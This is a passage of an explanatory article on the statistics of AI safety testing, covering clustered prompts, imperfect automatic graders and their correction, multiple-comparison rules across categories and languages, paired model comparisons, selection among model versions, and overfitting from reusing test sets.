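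Repeated attempts can still help developers locate weaknesses. Suppose ten attacks had succeeded. If all ten were in one scenario, the developer would know where to look for the weakness. If they were in ten different scenarios, nearly a fifth of the scenarios would be vulnerable, with no single fault to repair. Researchers at Princeton University make this point in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), arguing that testers should run every task several times and report how results vary within each task. Counts for each scenario would also let readers estimate r themselves.

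### The same questions or new ones

How much repeated runs help also depends on what the claim covers. A February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3), separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on one fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions that could have been in the set.

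Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the time when given 61 harmful coding requests ten times each. For a claim about those 61 requests, the only source of chance is variation in the model's answers, and the 95% margin of error is at most ±2.9 percentage points. For a claim about new requests of the same kind, the choice of requests matters too, so the margin ranges from ±2.9 points if r is 0 to ±9.1 points if r is 1. With enough runs of each request, only the margin for the original 61 would shrink to almost nothing.

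A release claim nearly always needs the second kind of margin, because users won't limit themselves to the developer's 61 requests. The first kind is useful for checking whether an update changed the model's behavior on a fixed set. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. So a developer could correctly report that its new model did better on the test without good evidence that it would do better on similar requests.

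To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences. In its simplest form, such a model describes the probability p of a correct answer as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + d

Here a is the language model's ability, and d is how easy or hard a particular question is. The values of d follow a bell curve, and software estimates a and the width of the curve together. A wide curve, like a high r, means that results depend mostly on which question the tester asks. The logarithm keeps every estimated probability between 0 and 1.

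Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three public benchmarks. A group of these models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logical arguments. Despite the similar averages, analysis with a mixed model found that their results on each table question were more consistent from run to run than on the logic questions, but varied more between questions. Extra runs would therefore add less to the table test than to the logic test. Mixed models also gave narrower intervals than simpler methods, but they require more assumptions, such as that the variation follows a bell curve.

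Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, use a Bayesian version of the same idea at the UK AI Security Institute. Their hierarchical models group runs by task and tasks by subject area. Each task has its own success rate, but the rates in one area come from a common distribution, which is estimated from all the tasks in that area. The estimate for a task with only a few runs therefore moves towards the average of the others, which makes results from small tests more stable. Luettgau and colleagues designed the method partly for tests with fewer than 20 results, since a single run of a long task can cost hundreds of dollars.

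Four models produced 11,650 results on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents. On most tasks, an agent either succeeded in all its attempts or failed in all of them. A beta-binomial model, which allows for this pattern, predicted the data better than an otherwise identical binomial model. If safety failures follow a similar pattern, with a few scenarios failing nearly always and the rest almost never, runs of the same scenario will be highly correlated, and the number of scenarios will matter much more than the number of runs.

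Neither method solves the problem of a test with no failures. A mixed model can't estimate how much the failure rate varies between prompts without any failures in the data. A Bayesian model will produce an answer, but it will come largely from the prior for that variation, and few people have any intuition about how large the variation is.

### When the grader is wrong

Even with independent cases, a test loses information if the grader makes mistakes. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe responses that it correctly leaves alone. If p is the true failure rate, the rate that the grader reports will on average be:

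observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term covers real failures that the grader catches, and the second covers safe responses that it flags by mistake.

A grader that flags nothing may still have missed failures. If it catches 80% of them, the rate of flagged responses is at least 0.8 × p, where p is the failure rate. Dividing the upper bound on the flagged rate by 0.8 therefore gives an upper bound on the failure rate, which is a quarter higher. After 300 independent cases with no flags, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.24% instead of 0.99%, and ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 373 clean cases instead of 299. The increase is modest if the 80% figure is correct.

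False flags distort the measured failure rate more when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 responses and a very good grader has a specificity of 99.9%. Among a million responses there are 100 failures and 999,900 safe responses, about 1,000 of which the grader flags by mistake. Even if the grader catches every real failure, about ten of every eleven flags are false, and the observed failure rate is 0.11%, eleven times the true rate. A developer with a tolerable rate of 0.1% would reject this model, although its true failure rate is a tenth of that limit.

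People can check the flagged responses and discard the false alarms, which in this example means reading 1,100 responses instead of a million. Missed failures are much harder to find. If the grader had caught only 80 of the 100 failures, the other 20 would be among nearly 999,000 unflagged responses. A person reading those at random would find about one failure in every 50,000.

Current graders are often far less accurate than in these examples. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automatic graders with human labels on 1,040 responses from two Llama models under attack. People judged 48 of the responses to be failures. For four of the graders, the results were:

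| Grader | Failures caught, of 48 | Safe responses flagged, of 992 | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |

The true rate according to the human labels was 4.6%. OpenAI Moderation, a content filter, reported a rate closer to this than Llama Guard 3 did, but only because its false flags offset the 35 of 48 failures it missed. A grader can therefore report about the right rate without being a good one. The HarmBench classifier raised few false flags, but its sensitivity was only 56%. At that sensitivity, the upper bound on the failure rate from a test with 300 clean cases would rise from 1% to almost 1.8%.

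All eight graders agreed on 928 of the responses. The other 112, which were harder to grade, included 39 of the 48 failures. Overall agreement with human labels is a poor measure of a grader's quality in a safety test, because a grader can agree on nearly every response and still miss a large share of the failures. Here, a grader that flagged nothing would have agreed with the human labels 95% of the time.

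A grader's accuracy also depends on the kind of responses it grades. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared model-based graders with human labels on 6,442 responses from typical adversarial tests, in which an attacker tries to make the model misbehave. On average, the graders did only slightly better than a coin flip, and they tended to exaggerate how often attacks succeeded. Their mistakes especially inflated the measured success of Best-of-N, an attack that tries many variations of a prompt, because each additional variation is another chance of a false flag. A developer therefore can't assume that a grader's sensitivity on ordinary conversations will hold in an adversarial test.

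Having the same grader rate a response several times helps little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one response by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. These ratings are also clustered, with the response as the cluster, because a grader that misgrades a response once usually misgrades it again.

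### Correcting for the grader with human labels

If testers know the grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models. People and the grader label the same sample of responses, and comparing their labels gives estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The paper adds the uncertainty in these estimates to the uncertainty from the test itself.

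The added uncertainty can be much larger than the original. Suppose that a grader flags 3% of 10,000 independent responses. On a separate set labelled by people, it caught 40 of 50 failures and wrongly flagged four of 200 safe responses, so its estimated sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 98%. The corrected failure rate is (3% − 2%)/(80% − 2%), or about 1.3%. The correction widens the margin of error from ±0.3 percentage points to about ±2.5, which is larger than the estimate itself. Nearly all of that margin comes from the small number of labelled safe responses. Four false flags are too few to distinguish a specificity of 98% from one of 97% or 99%, and the corrected failure rate would be close to zero at 97% but more than 2% at 99%.

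Labelling more of the safe responses by hand would reduce this margin, but automatically grading another million responses would hardly change it. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot sample, perhaps ten of each kind, and then labelling more of whichever kind contributes most to the uncertainty. In one of their examples, with a much less accurate grader, getting an interval less than ten percentage points wide takes about 200 human labels, even with unlimited automatic grading. That precision may be enough to estimate the average quality of a chatbot's answers, but it is useless for showing that a failure rate is below 1%.

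It may then be better not to use the automatic grader's results at all. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a failure rate is below a set limit using a small human-labelled sample and a large automatically graded one. The method adjusts the limit for the grader's errors, then lowers it further to allow for uncertainty about those errors. The paper also derives when this beats testing with the human labels alone. If the grader catches 80% of failures and the model's failure rate is near a limit of 1%, the grader must wrongly flag fewer than about 0.5% of safe responses. For a limit of 0.1%, the maximum is about 0.05%. None of the four graders in the table above would meet even the first requirement, although the HarmBench classifier comes close on false flags.

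Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method's approximations may be inaccurate when failures are rare, and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds for such cases. A more basic problem is that a random human-labelled sample will contain too few failures to estimate the grader's sensitivity well. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, collecting 50 failures would take about half a million labels. Testers can write examples of failures themselves or take them from a weaker model, but the grader may detect those more easily than failures of the model they want to release.

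Lee and colleagues argue that the correction still works when the labelled sample has a different mix of failures and safe responses, as long as the grader's errors depend only on whether a response is really a failure. A developer could then measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them for many models. But Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a grader's error rates can differ between models. Fiedler used two graders to mark two language models' answers to biology questions. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which for one grader was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, the comparison favored the wrong model with high confidence.

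Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error elsewhere in the calculation by about eleven, so a poor grader makes the correction unreliable. Fiedler found that another method, prediction-powered inference, usually did better, as did Feng and colleagues. It starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the grader-measured failure rates on the full test and on that sample. If the grader is poor, the method gives the adjustment little weight. It generally needs new human labels for every model, which costs more but avoids the assumption that the grader's error rates are the same for all models.

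The losses from clustering and grading also compound. Suppose a developer has 300 clean results from 30 templates with ten prompts each, a within-template correlation of 0.1, and a grader that catches 80% of failures. Clustering makes the 300 results equivalent to about 158 independent ones, which raises the approximate upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to 1.9%. The failures the grader misses raise it to nearly 2.4%. To get back to 1% with the same kind of prompts and the same grader, the developer would need about 71 templates.

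## Many metrics, languages and model versions

A release decision usually rests on many tests. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, which makes 112 combinations. Suppose a developer checks whether its new model is worse than the previous one in each combination, using a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the new model is no worse in any combination and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^112, or 99.7%. On average, 5.6 combinations would look worse by chance.

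When tests are related, fewer releases have a false alarm, but often not many fewer. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and compared all six pairs. Six independent comparisons would find at least one false difference about 26% of the time. The simulated comparisons did so 19% of the time, almost four times the intended 5%.

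The usual remedy is to make each test stricter as the number of tests grows. Whether a developer needs to do this depends on how it uses the results to decide whether to release the model.

### When every cell must pass

Suppose a developer will release a model only if the upper bound on its failure rate is below 1% in every one of the 112 cells. With no failures allowed, that takes 299 clean cases per cell. Although there are 112 tests, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of releasing an unsafe model is still at most 5%:

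1. An unsafe model has a failure rate of 1% or more in at least one cell. Pick one such cell.
2. The developer releases the model only if it passes all 112 tests, including the one in this cell.
3. The model has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing all of them.

Statisticians call this the intersection-union argument. It works for any number of cells, however closely their results are related, as long as the developer doesn't drop a cell after seeing its result. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) applied the idea to manufactured products that must meet several standards. It showed that testing each property separately, and accepting the product only if all of them pass, can keep the risk of accepting a bad product at exactly the chosen level.

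A safe model is more likely to be rejected when it has 112 chances to fail. The FDA, the US drug regulator, describes the same problem in its 2022 guidance on trials with several goals. A migraine drug may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. If a good drug has an 80% chance of succeeding on each and the two results are independent, its chance of succeeding on both is only 64%. Some people have proposed compensating by raising the false-positive rate allowed on each test from 5% to 6% or 7%. The FDA rightly rejects this, since a drug that relieved only one of the symptoms would then be approved more often.

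With 112 cells, a rule that allows no failures is unworkable. The table shows the results for a model that fails 0.1% of the time in every cell, a tenth of the 1% limit, assuming the cells are independent. Under each rule, a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing any given cell.

| Failures allowed per cell | Cases per cell | Total cases | Chance of passing one cell | Chance of passing all 112 |
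|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 33,488 | 74% | practically 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 52,976 | 92% | less than 0.01% |
| 3 | 773 | 86,576 | 99.2% | 40% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 117,488 | 99.9% | 92% |

Using about three and a half times as many test cases changes the rule from one that rejects practically every model to one that nearly always accepts this model, with the same protection against unsafe models.

### Passing because the test found nothing

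The intersection-union argument requires each test to provide evidence that the model is safe. Many release checks instead block a new model only if there is significant evidence that it is worse. Small tests rarely produce significant evidence, so under this rule a developer can improve its chances of passing by testing less.

In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated a new model that was slightly worse than the rules allowed in one of 32 categories and better than the old model in the other 31, with 512 test cases per category. The new model passed a check for significant harm 99.7% of the time. It passed a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the model is no more than a set amount worse, 2.6% of the time. When its measured scores were simply compared with the limit, it passed 41% of the time.

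Correcting for the number of categories made the check for harm less protective. With one category, the bad model passed the check 93% of the time. With 32, each test required stronger evidence to flag harm, so the harm was even easier to miss. A correction that prevents false alarms about safe models can therefore increase false passes.

The harm in this simulation was hard to detect because the model was 2.2 points worse and the limit was 2 points. But the same problem occurs with much larger differences if the test is imprecise. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, the new model is 20 points worse, the limit is 5 points, and the measurement has a standard error of 10 points. The model would pass the check for harm 56% of the time and the non-inferiority test less than 0.1% of the time.

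Non-inferiority tests need far more data to approve an updated model. Zhang and colleagues also tried their method on small networks that read handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 test examples of each digit. No updated network passed in any of the ten runs, even though further training had improved average accuracy in one set of five runs.

### When each cell makes its own claim

If a model fails in some cells, its developer may still want to use it in the others, for example by launching only in the languages that passed. The intersection-union argument doesn't cover this, because every cell is now a separate chance for a false pass. If the true failure rate were 1% in all 112 cells and each cell were tested with 299 cases, between five and six cells would pass on average. The same problem arises if a developer publishes 112 upper bounds and wants 95% confidence that all of them are correct.

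The family-wise error rate is the chance of making at least one false claim in a set. The simplest way to keep it at 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of claims. The chance that at least one of 112 errors occurs can't be more than the sum of their separate chances, so 112 tests at 0.05/112 give at most 5% in total, however the tests are related. The number of clean cases per cell is then:

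n = ln(0.05/112) / ln(0.99) ≈ 768

Each cell needs 768 clean cases instead of 299, for a total of 86,016. With only 299 clean cases per cell, the joint upper bound would be about 2.5%. The number of cases needed per cell rises slowly as cells are added, and doubling the number of cells to 224 would add only 69 cases per cell.

The Holm procedure also keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% but lets more cells pass. A cell's p-value here is the chance of a result at least this good if the true failure rate were 1%, which is 0.99^n for n clean cases. The developer compares the lowest p-value with 5% divided by the number of cells, the next lowest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on. When a p-value is above its limit, the procedure stops, and only the cells before that one pass.

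The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among all claims made. With m cells, the limit for the cell in position i is 5% × i/m. The developer finds the last cell in the ranking that meets its limit, then passes that cell and every cell above it.

An invented example with five cells, none of which had a failure, shows the difference:

| Cell | Clean cases | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
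|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.24% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| B | 445 | 1.14% | 1% | 1.25% | 2% |
| C | 380 | 2.19% | 1% | 1.67% | 3% |
| D | 310 | 4.44% | 1% | 2.5% | 4% |
| E | 250 | 8.11% | 1% | 5% | 5% |

Without a correction, A, B, C and D would all pass. A, B and C pass under Benjamini-Hochberg, A and B pass under Holm, and only A passes under Bonferroni. Holm is usually better than Bonferroni for pass-or-fail decisions because it gives the same protection and never results in fewer cells passing. Bonferroni is easier to use when a developer wants to publish an upper bound for every cell.

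Benjamini-Hochberg is useful when researchers are searching many results and can accept a few false ones. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of whether language models have consistent preferences, uses it across many series of related choices. It could also help a developer decide which of 112 cells to send to human reviewers. It seems a poor basis for declaring cells safe, because a false pass on biological weapons is just as dangerous when 19 other passes are correct. Its guarantee also depends on how the tests are related, unlike those of Bonferroni and Holm.

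One decision can combine both kinds of rule. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides whether to ship a product change. The change must improve at least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, without noticeably harming any guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played. The success metrics need a correction because an improvement in any of them is enough. All the guardrail metrics must pass, so they need no correction, but the experiment has to be larger to avoid rejecting good changes too often.

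Corrections can also change the conclusions of ordinary language-model comparisons. When Mandujano Reyes compared six real models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three did after either Bonferroni or Holm. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, ranked nine models and applied Holm to all 36 pairs. Three of the eight pairs of adjacent models in the ranking did not differ significantly. The correction has to cover every comparison researchers made, including those they don't report.

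An evaluation that corrects for multiple comparisons needs more questions to keep the same chance of detecting a real difference. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the required number by about 2.1.

### Averages that hide a bad category

A developer can avoid 112 separate tests by combining all the cells into one rate. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 responded safely to 94.67% of the harmful requests through the API, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the difference came from one policy area, illegal substances. If all 16 areas had the same number of prompts, Mythos 5.1 must have scored at least 13 percentage points lower than Opus 5 in that area to account for more than half of the difference.

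A problem in only one language would be even harder to see. With 112 cells of equal size, a drop from 99% safe responses to 50% in one cell would lower the overall rate by 0.44 points, which is less than Anthropic's margin of error of ±0.73 points on that rate.

Results with no failures have the same weakness. If each of the 112 cells had 300 cases, or 33,600 in total, and none failed, the upper bound on the average failure rate would be about 0.009%. But a model that failed 1% of the time in one cell and never in the others would also have an average failure rate of about 0.009%. The combined test therefore can't support a much tighter upper bound on the worst cell's failure rate than that cell's own 300 cases do.

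Drug trials often combine outcomes because the most serious ones are too rare to test separately. The FDA cites a kidney trial that counted whichever of three events came first for each patient: kidney failure, death, or a doubling of a blood marker for kidney damage. Doublings made up 52% of these first events and deaths 29%. In a trial like this, a drug could prevent enough of the milder events to improve the combined result while causing more deaths. The FDA therefore expects companies to examine each outcome separately.

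A reasonable compromise for a model release is to require a separate pass in each of the few areas where a failure could do the most harm, and to combine the results from the milder areas. The developer should choose these groups before the test. Otherwise it could hide a bad cell by combining it with enough good ones.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Developers often want to know whether a new model is worse than the one it will replace. If both models answer the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt gives a more precise answer than comparing their overall rates. Miller gives the variance of the difference between models A and B as:

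Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the models tend to find the same prompts difficult, so subtracting it makes the estimate of the difference more precise. It is zero when each model gets a separate set of prompts.

Suppose the old model fails 20 of 1,000 prompts and the new one fails 32. If the developer looks only at the two rates, the difference is 1.2 percentage points with a margin of error of ±1.4 points, which could easily be chance. Now suppose both models fail on the same 18 prompts, so the old model fails alone on two and the new model fails alone on 14. If the developer compares the models prompt by prompt, the margin of error for the difference is only ±0.8 points.

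An exact calculation gives the same conclusion. If neither model were worse, each of the 16 prompts on which only one of them failed would be equally likely to count against either model, like a coin flip. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would then be about 0.4%. Prompts on which both models failed or both succeeded don't affect the result.

Pairing also reduces the number of prompts a developer needs. In Miller's example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a difference of three percentage points with 80% probability takes 969 questions with pairing and about 1,450 without it. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of questions, so safety tests, which often must detect much smaller differences, need many more.

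Paired tests still require corrections, since a developer that runs one in each of 112 cells will see five or six false alarms on average. They also measure only the change from the old model, which may have been unsafe. Zhang and colleagues warn that small permitted declines can add up over several releases. Ten releases that each lose half a percentage point would lose five points in total, even though each one passed. Comparing every new model with one fixed reference would prevent this.

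### Choosing among versions

Before a release, developers train and compare many versions of a model. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance of at least one pass in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The attempts may be single tests of ten unsafe versions or ten tests of one version, each with new cases. Versions from the same training run tend to fail on the same prompts, so the chance that at least one of ten passes a shared test is usually lower than 40%. It would be 5% if all ten responded identically.

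Zhang and colleagues simulated a search through 100 versions, all slightly too unsafe to release. A developer that released whichever version passed would have released an unsafe one 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% allowed chance of wrongly passing a version by the number of versions reduced this to 3%. To show a failure rate below 1% when choosing among ten versions, each version would need 528 test cases without a failure instead of 299. If a version has to pass on every combination of metric and language, the developer doesn't also have to divide by the number of combinations.

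A developer can avoid the extra cases by using separate development data to choose one version, then testing only that version on new cases. It can also order the versions beforehand and test each at the full 5% significance level, provided it stops at the first failure. Changing the model in response to its test results, or ending a test early because the results look good, creates further chances of a false pass that these corrections don't account for.

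Choosing the best result also makes the measured failure rate too low. Suppose ten versions all have a true failure rate of 1% and the developer tests each on 300 independent cases. The version with the fewest failures will have 0.7 on average, an apparent failure rate of about 0.24%. There is a 40% chance that at least one version has no failures. This effect, known as the winner's curse, also occurs when the developer chooses a system prompt or a setting. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it occurs even though changing a prompt doesn't change the model.

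In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of the winner's curse on 14 public capability benchmarks. They repeatedly drew smaller random sets of tasks, ranked the models on each set, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded the same model's score on all the tasks. After adjusting for the smaller sets, they found that the top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points too high. The estimate was 0.9 points on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

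Selection can mislead even with one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes a change that makes a model worse by one point, measured with a standard error of one point. A developer who keeps the change only if it appears to help will keep it about 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear to improve the model by about half a point on average.

The share of released models that are safe also depends on how many unsafe versions the developer started with. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) gives an example with 500 versions, of which only ten are good enough to release. Each version must pass 12 tests for the same flaw. A single test misses the flaw in 30% of bad versions and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. If the tests' underlying scores have a correlation of 0.2, about six good versions and 0.4 bad ones pass on average, so about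 94% of the versions that pass are good. If the correlation is really 0.4, about seven good versions and 4.3 bad ones pass, and the share falls to 62%.

Adding tests can restore that share, but it also leads the developer to reject many good versions. With 100 bad versions for every good one, Pollanen calculates that eight independent tests would make 99% of the passing versions good. With a correlation of 0.3 between tests, it would take 74 tests, and the developer would reject 70% of its good versions. These figures depend on assumed error rates, which few developers have measured. To estimate those error rates, a developer needs versions it already knows to be safe or unsafe.

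## Using the same test set again

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 independent cases and finds 20 failures. It reads the 20 prompts, trains the model to refuse requests like them, and runs the same 1,000 cases again, this time with no failures. The rule of three would normally put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, but it doesn't apply here because the developer used the first results to build the second model.

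The training may have taught the model to refuse the whole class of requests that caused trouble, so that its failure rate is close to zero. Or it may have taught the model to refuse those 20 prompts and little else, so that about 2% of new requests would still end in a failure. Both models would pass the rerun, so the developer can't tell from the clean result which one it has. The same is true if the developer leaves the model alone and adds an instruction against the failures to its system prompt. A fresh test of 300 cases would let the developer tell them apart, since a model that fails 2% of the time has only a 0.2% chance of passing it.

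The rerun is still useful because it shows that the change fixed the 20 known failures and broke none of the other 980 cases. If the developer looked only at the failures when making the change, those 980 cases are still a fair sample of the requests that the old model handled safely. This allows a cruder calculation that splits the 5% chance of error equally between two bounds. The old model failed on at most 3.1% of all requests, based on the first run, and the new model fails on at most 0.4% of the requests that the old one handled safely, based on the second. The new model's failure rate is therefore at most about 3.4%, even if the training fixed nothing beyond the 20 prompts. This is more than ten times the 0.3% that the rerun seems to support. The 3.4% bound no longer holds if the developer also studied the cases that passed, or fixes and retests the model on the same cases a second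 time.

Adaptive overfitting occurs when a model's score on a test set improves more than its performance on new cases because earlier results on that set influenced the model.

### How quickly the error can grow

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied the problem in machine learning competitions, where contestants submit entries again and again and see their scores each time. They begin with the harmless version, in which k models are fixed before anyone sees a result. With n independent cases, the chance that at least one measured failure rate is wrong by more than ε is at most:

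2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives:

ε = √(ln(2k/0.05) / (2n))

For 1,000 cases, the error is at most 4.3 percentage points with one model and 6.4 points with 100. This limit grows slowly with the number of models, k, because k is inside a logarithm. The formula holds for any true failure rate, so it is much looser than the exact bound for a test with no failures, which rises from 0.30% to 0.76% when the developer tests 100 models instead of one.

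Once the developer chooses each model after seeing earlier results, k is no longer the right number. The test cases helped to determine which model came next, so that model isn't independent of them. To repair the formula, we can count every model that the developer might have tested under every possible sequence of results. Suppose it learns only whether each model passed or failed. There is one possible first model, two possible second models and four possible third ones, or 1,023 in total over ten rounds. If it learns the exact number of failures, each result has 1,001 possible values and the count grows far faster. These are the resulting limits for 1,000 cases:

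| Models tested | All fixed in advance | Each chosen after pass-or-fail results | Each chosen after exact failure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 points | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 5.5 points | 7.3 points | 18 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 19 points | 59 points |

These are worst cases, and a developer who isn't trying to exploit the test will probably stay well below them. But large errors are possible in practice. Blum and Hardt describe an attack by a contestant who has to label items as 0 or 1 and knows nothing about the right answers. The contestant submits k lists of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. On average, the kept lists are right slightly more than half the time on the test items, and the vote combines these small advantages into a larger one. With n test items, the error grows in proportion to √(k/n). With 1,000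 items and 1,000 random lists, the combined list would score about 71% on the test but do no better than chance on other items. If the contestant had fixed 1,000 lists in advance, the error would be at most 7.3 points.

The contestant in this attack sees only scores. A developer who reads the failed prompts learns much more in each round, and none of the limits in the table apply to that developer.

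### Algorithms that protect a reused test set

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues show how an ordinary analysis can go wrong without any intent to cheat. They generated 10,000 random attributes for each record and assigned the labels by coin flip, so no method could predict the labels more than 50% of the time. An analyst then picked the 500 attributes that correlated best with the labels in the training data, among those whose correlation also showed up in a held-out set of 10,000 records. A simple classifier built from these attributes scored over 63% on the held-out set, because the analyst had already used that set to check the attributes.

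Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that stands between the analyst and the held-out set:

1. The analyst asks for an average, such as a model's failure rate.
2. The program calculates it on both the held-out set and an open set that the analyst can use freely.
3. If the two results are close, the program returns the one from the open set.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the held-out result with some random noise, and deducts one from a budget.
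5. When the budget is used up, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. The method comes from differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics without revealing much about any individual record. An analyst who can't learn about individual test cases can't fit a model to them. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true value until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out cases, as long as few of the questions reveal overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy.

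However, the guarantee requires very large test sets. With the constants in the proof, answering 100 questions to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 138 million held-out cases, even with the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues say these constants are not meant for direct use. Their experiment used less cautious ones, so the proof doesn't cover its result.

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, keeps only the best score so far accurate. It compares each new model's error rate with the lowest rate it has released. If the new rate is lower by at least a set margin, the Ladder rounds it and releases it. Otherwise it repeats the old one. An error rate can't fall below zero, so with a margin of five percentage points there can be only about 20 improvements, and the contestant learns little from the other submissions. With k submissions and n test cases, the error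 in the best score is at most proportional to the cube root of log(kn)/n, however the contestant chooses the models.

This guarantee is also weak at realistic sizes. With 100 submissions and 1,000 cases, even the best choice of margin only limits the error to about 33 percentage points. A million cases reduce that to 3.3 points, which is still too large to show that a failure rate is below 0.1%. A participant with several accounts can weaken the guarantee further. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Separate teams at one company that share their results would presumably have the same effect.

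The Ladder algorithm helps explain why ordinary reuse of a test set often causes less trouble than it could in theory. Blum and Hardt point out that people who only check whether their latest version is well ahead of the previous best are in effect following the algorithm.

### Image classifiers and prediction contests

Two studies from 2019 measured how much damage reuse had done in practice. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost ten years, using new images from the same sources and the original labelling instructions. Models' accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

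Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because their new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidate images, they could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly. The pattern across models also suggests that adaptive overfitting did not cause the drop. Newer models had the most opportunity to fit the old tests, so overfitting should have made their scores fall the most. Instead their scores tended to fall less, and the ranking hardly changed. An extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one.

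That conclusion attributes little of the increase in errors to test reuse, but it isn't reassuring for safety claims. The best ImageNet model's error rate rose from 17% to 28% on new images that researchers had carefully chosen to match the originals as closely as possible. A developer writing a new safety test could just as easily change the population of cases the test draws from without noticing.

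Contests on the website Kaggle avoid this problem, because organizers usually divide a single test set at random into a public and a private part. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and the private part determines the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, most of them with well over a thousand entries. Even among the best entries, the gap was typically less than one percentage point. Most of the exceptions had test sets that were very small or not split at random. One such contest had only 400 public and 100 private cases.

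*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) gives a further explanation. Models that researchers propose for ImageNet tend to make similar predictions, so testing many of them is less likely to produce a high score by chance than testing the same number of unrelated models.

A gap of less than one percentage point is small when a classifier mislabels a fifth of all images. In a safety test where the tolerable failure rate is 0.1%, the same gap could mean that the true rate is ten times the limit. A language model may also have read the test questions and answers during training, whereas Kaggle contestants never saw the answers.

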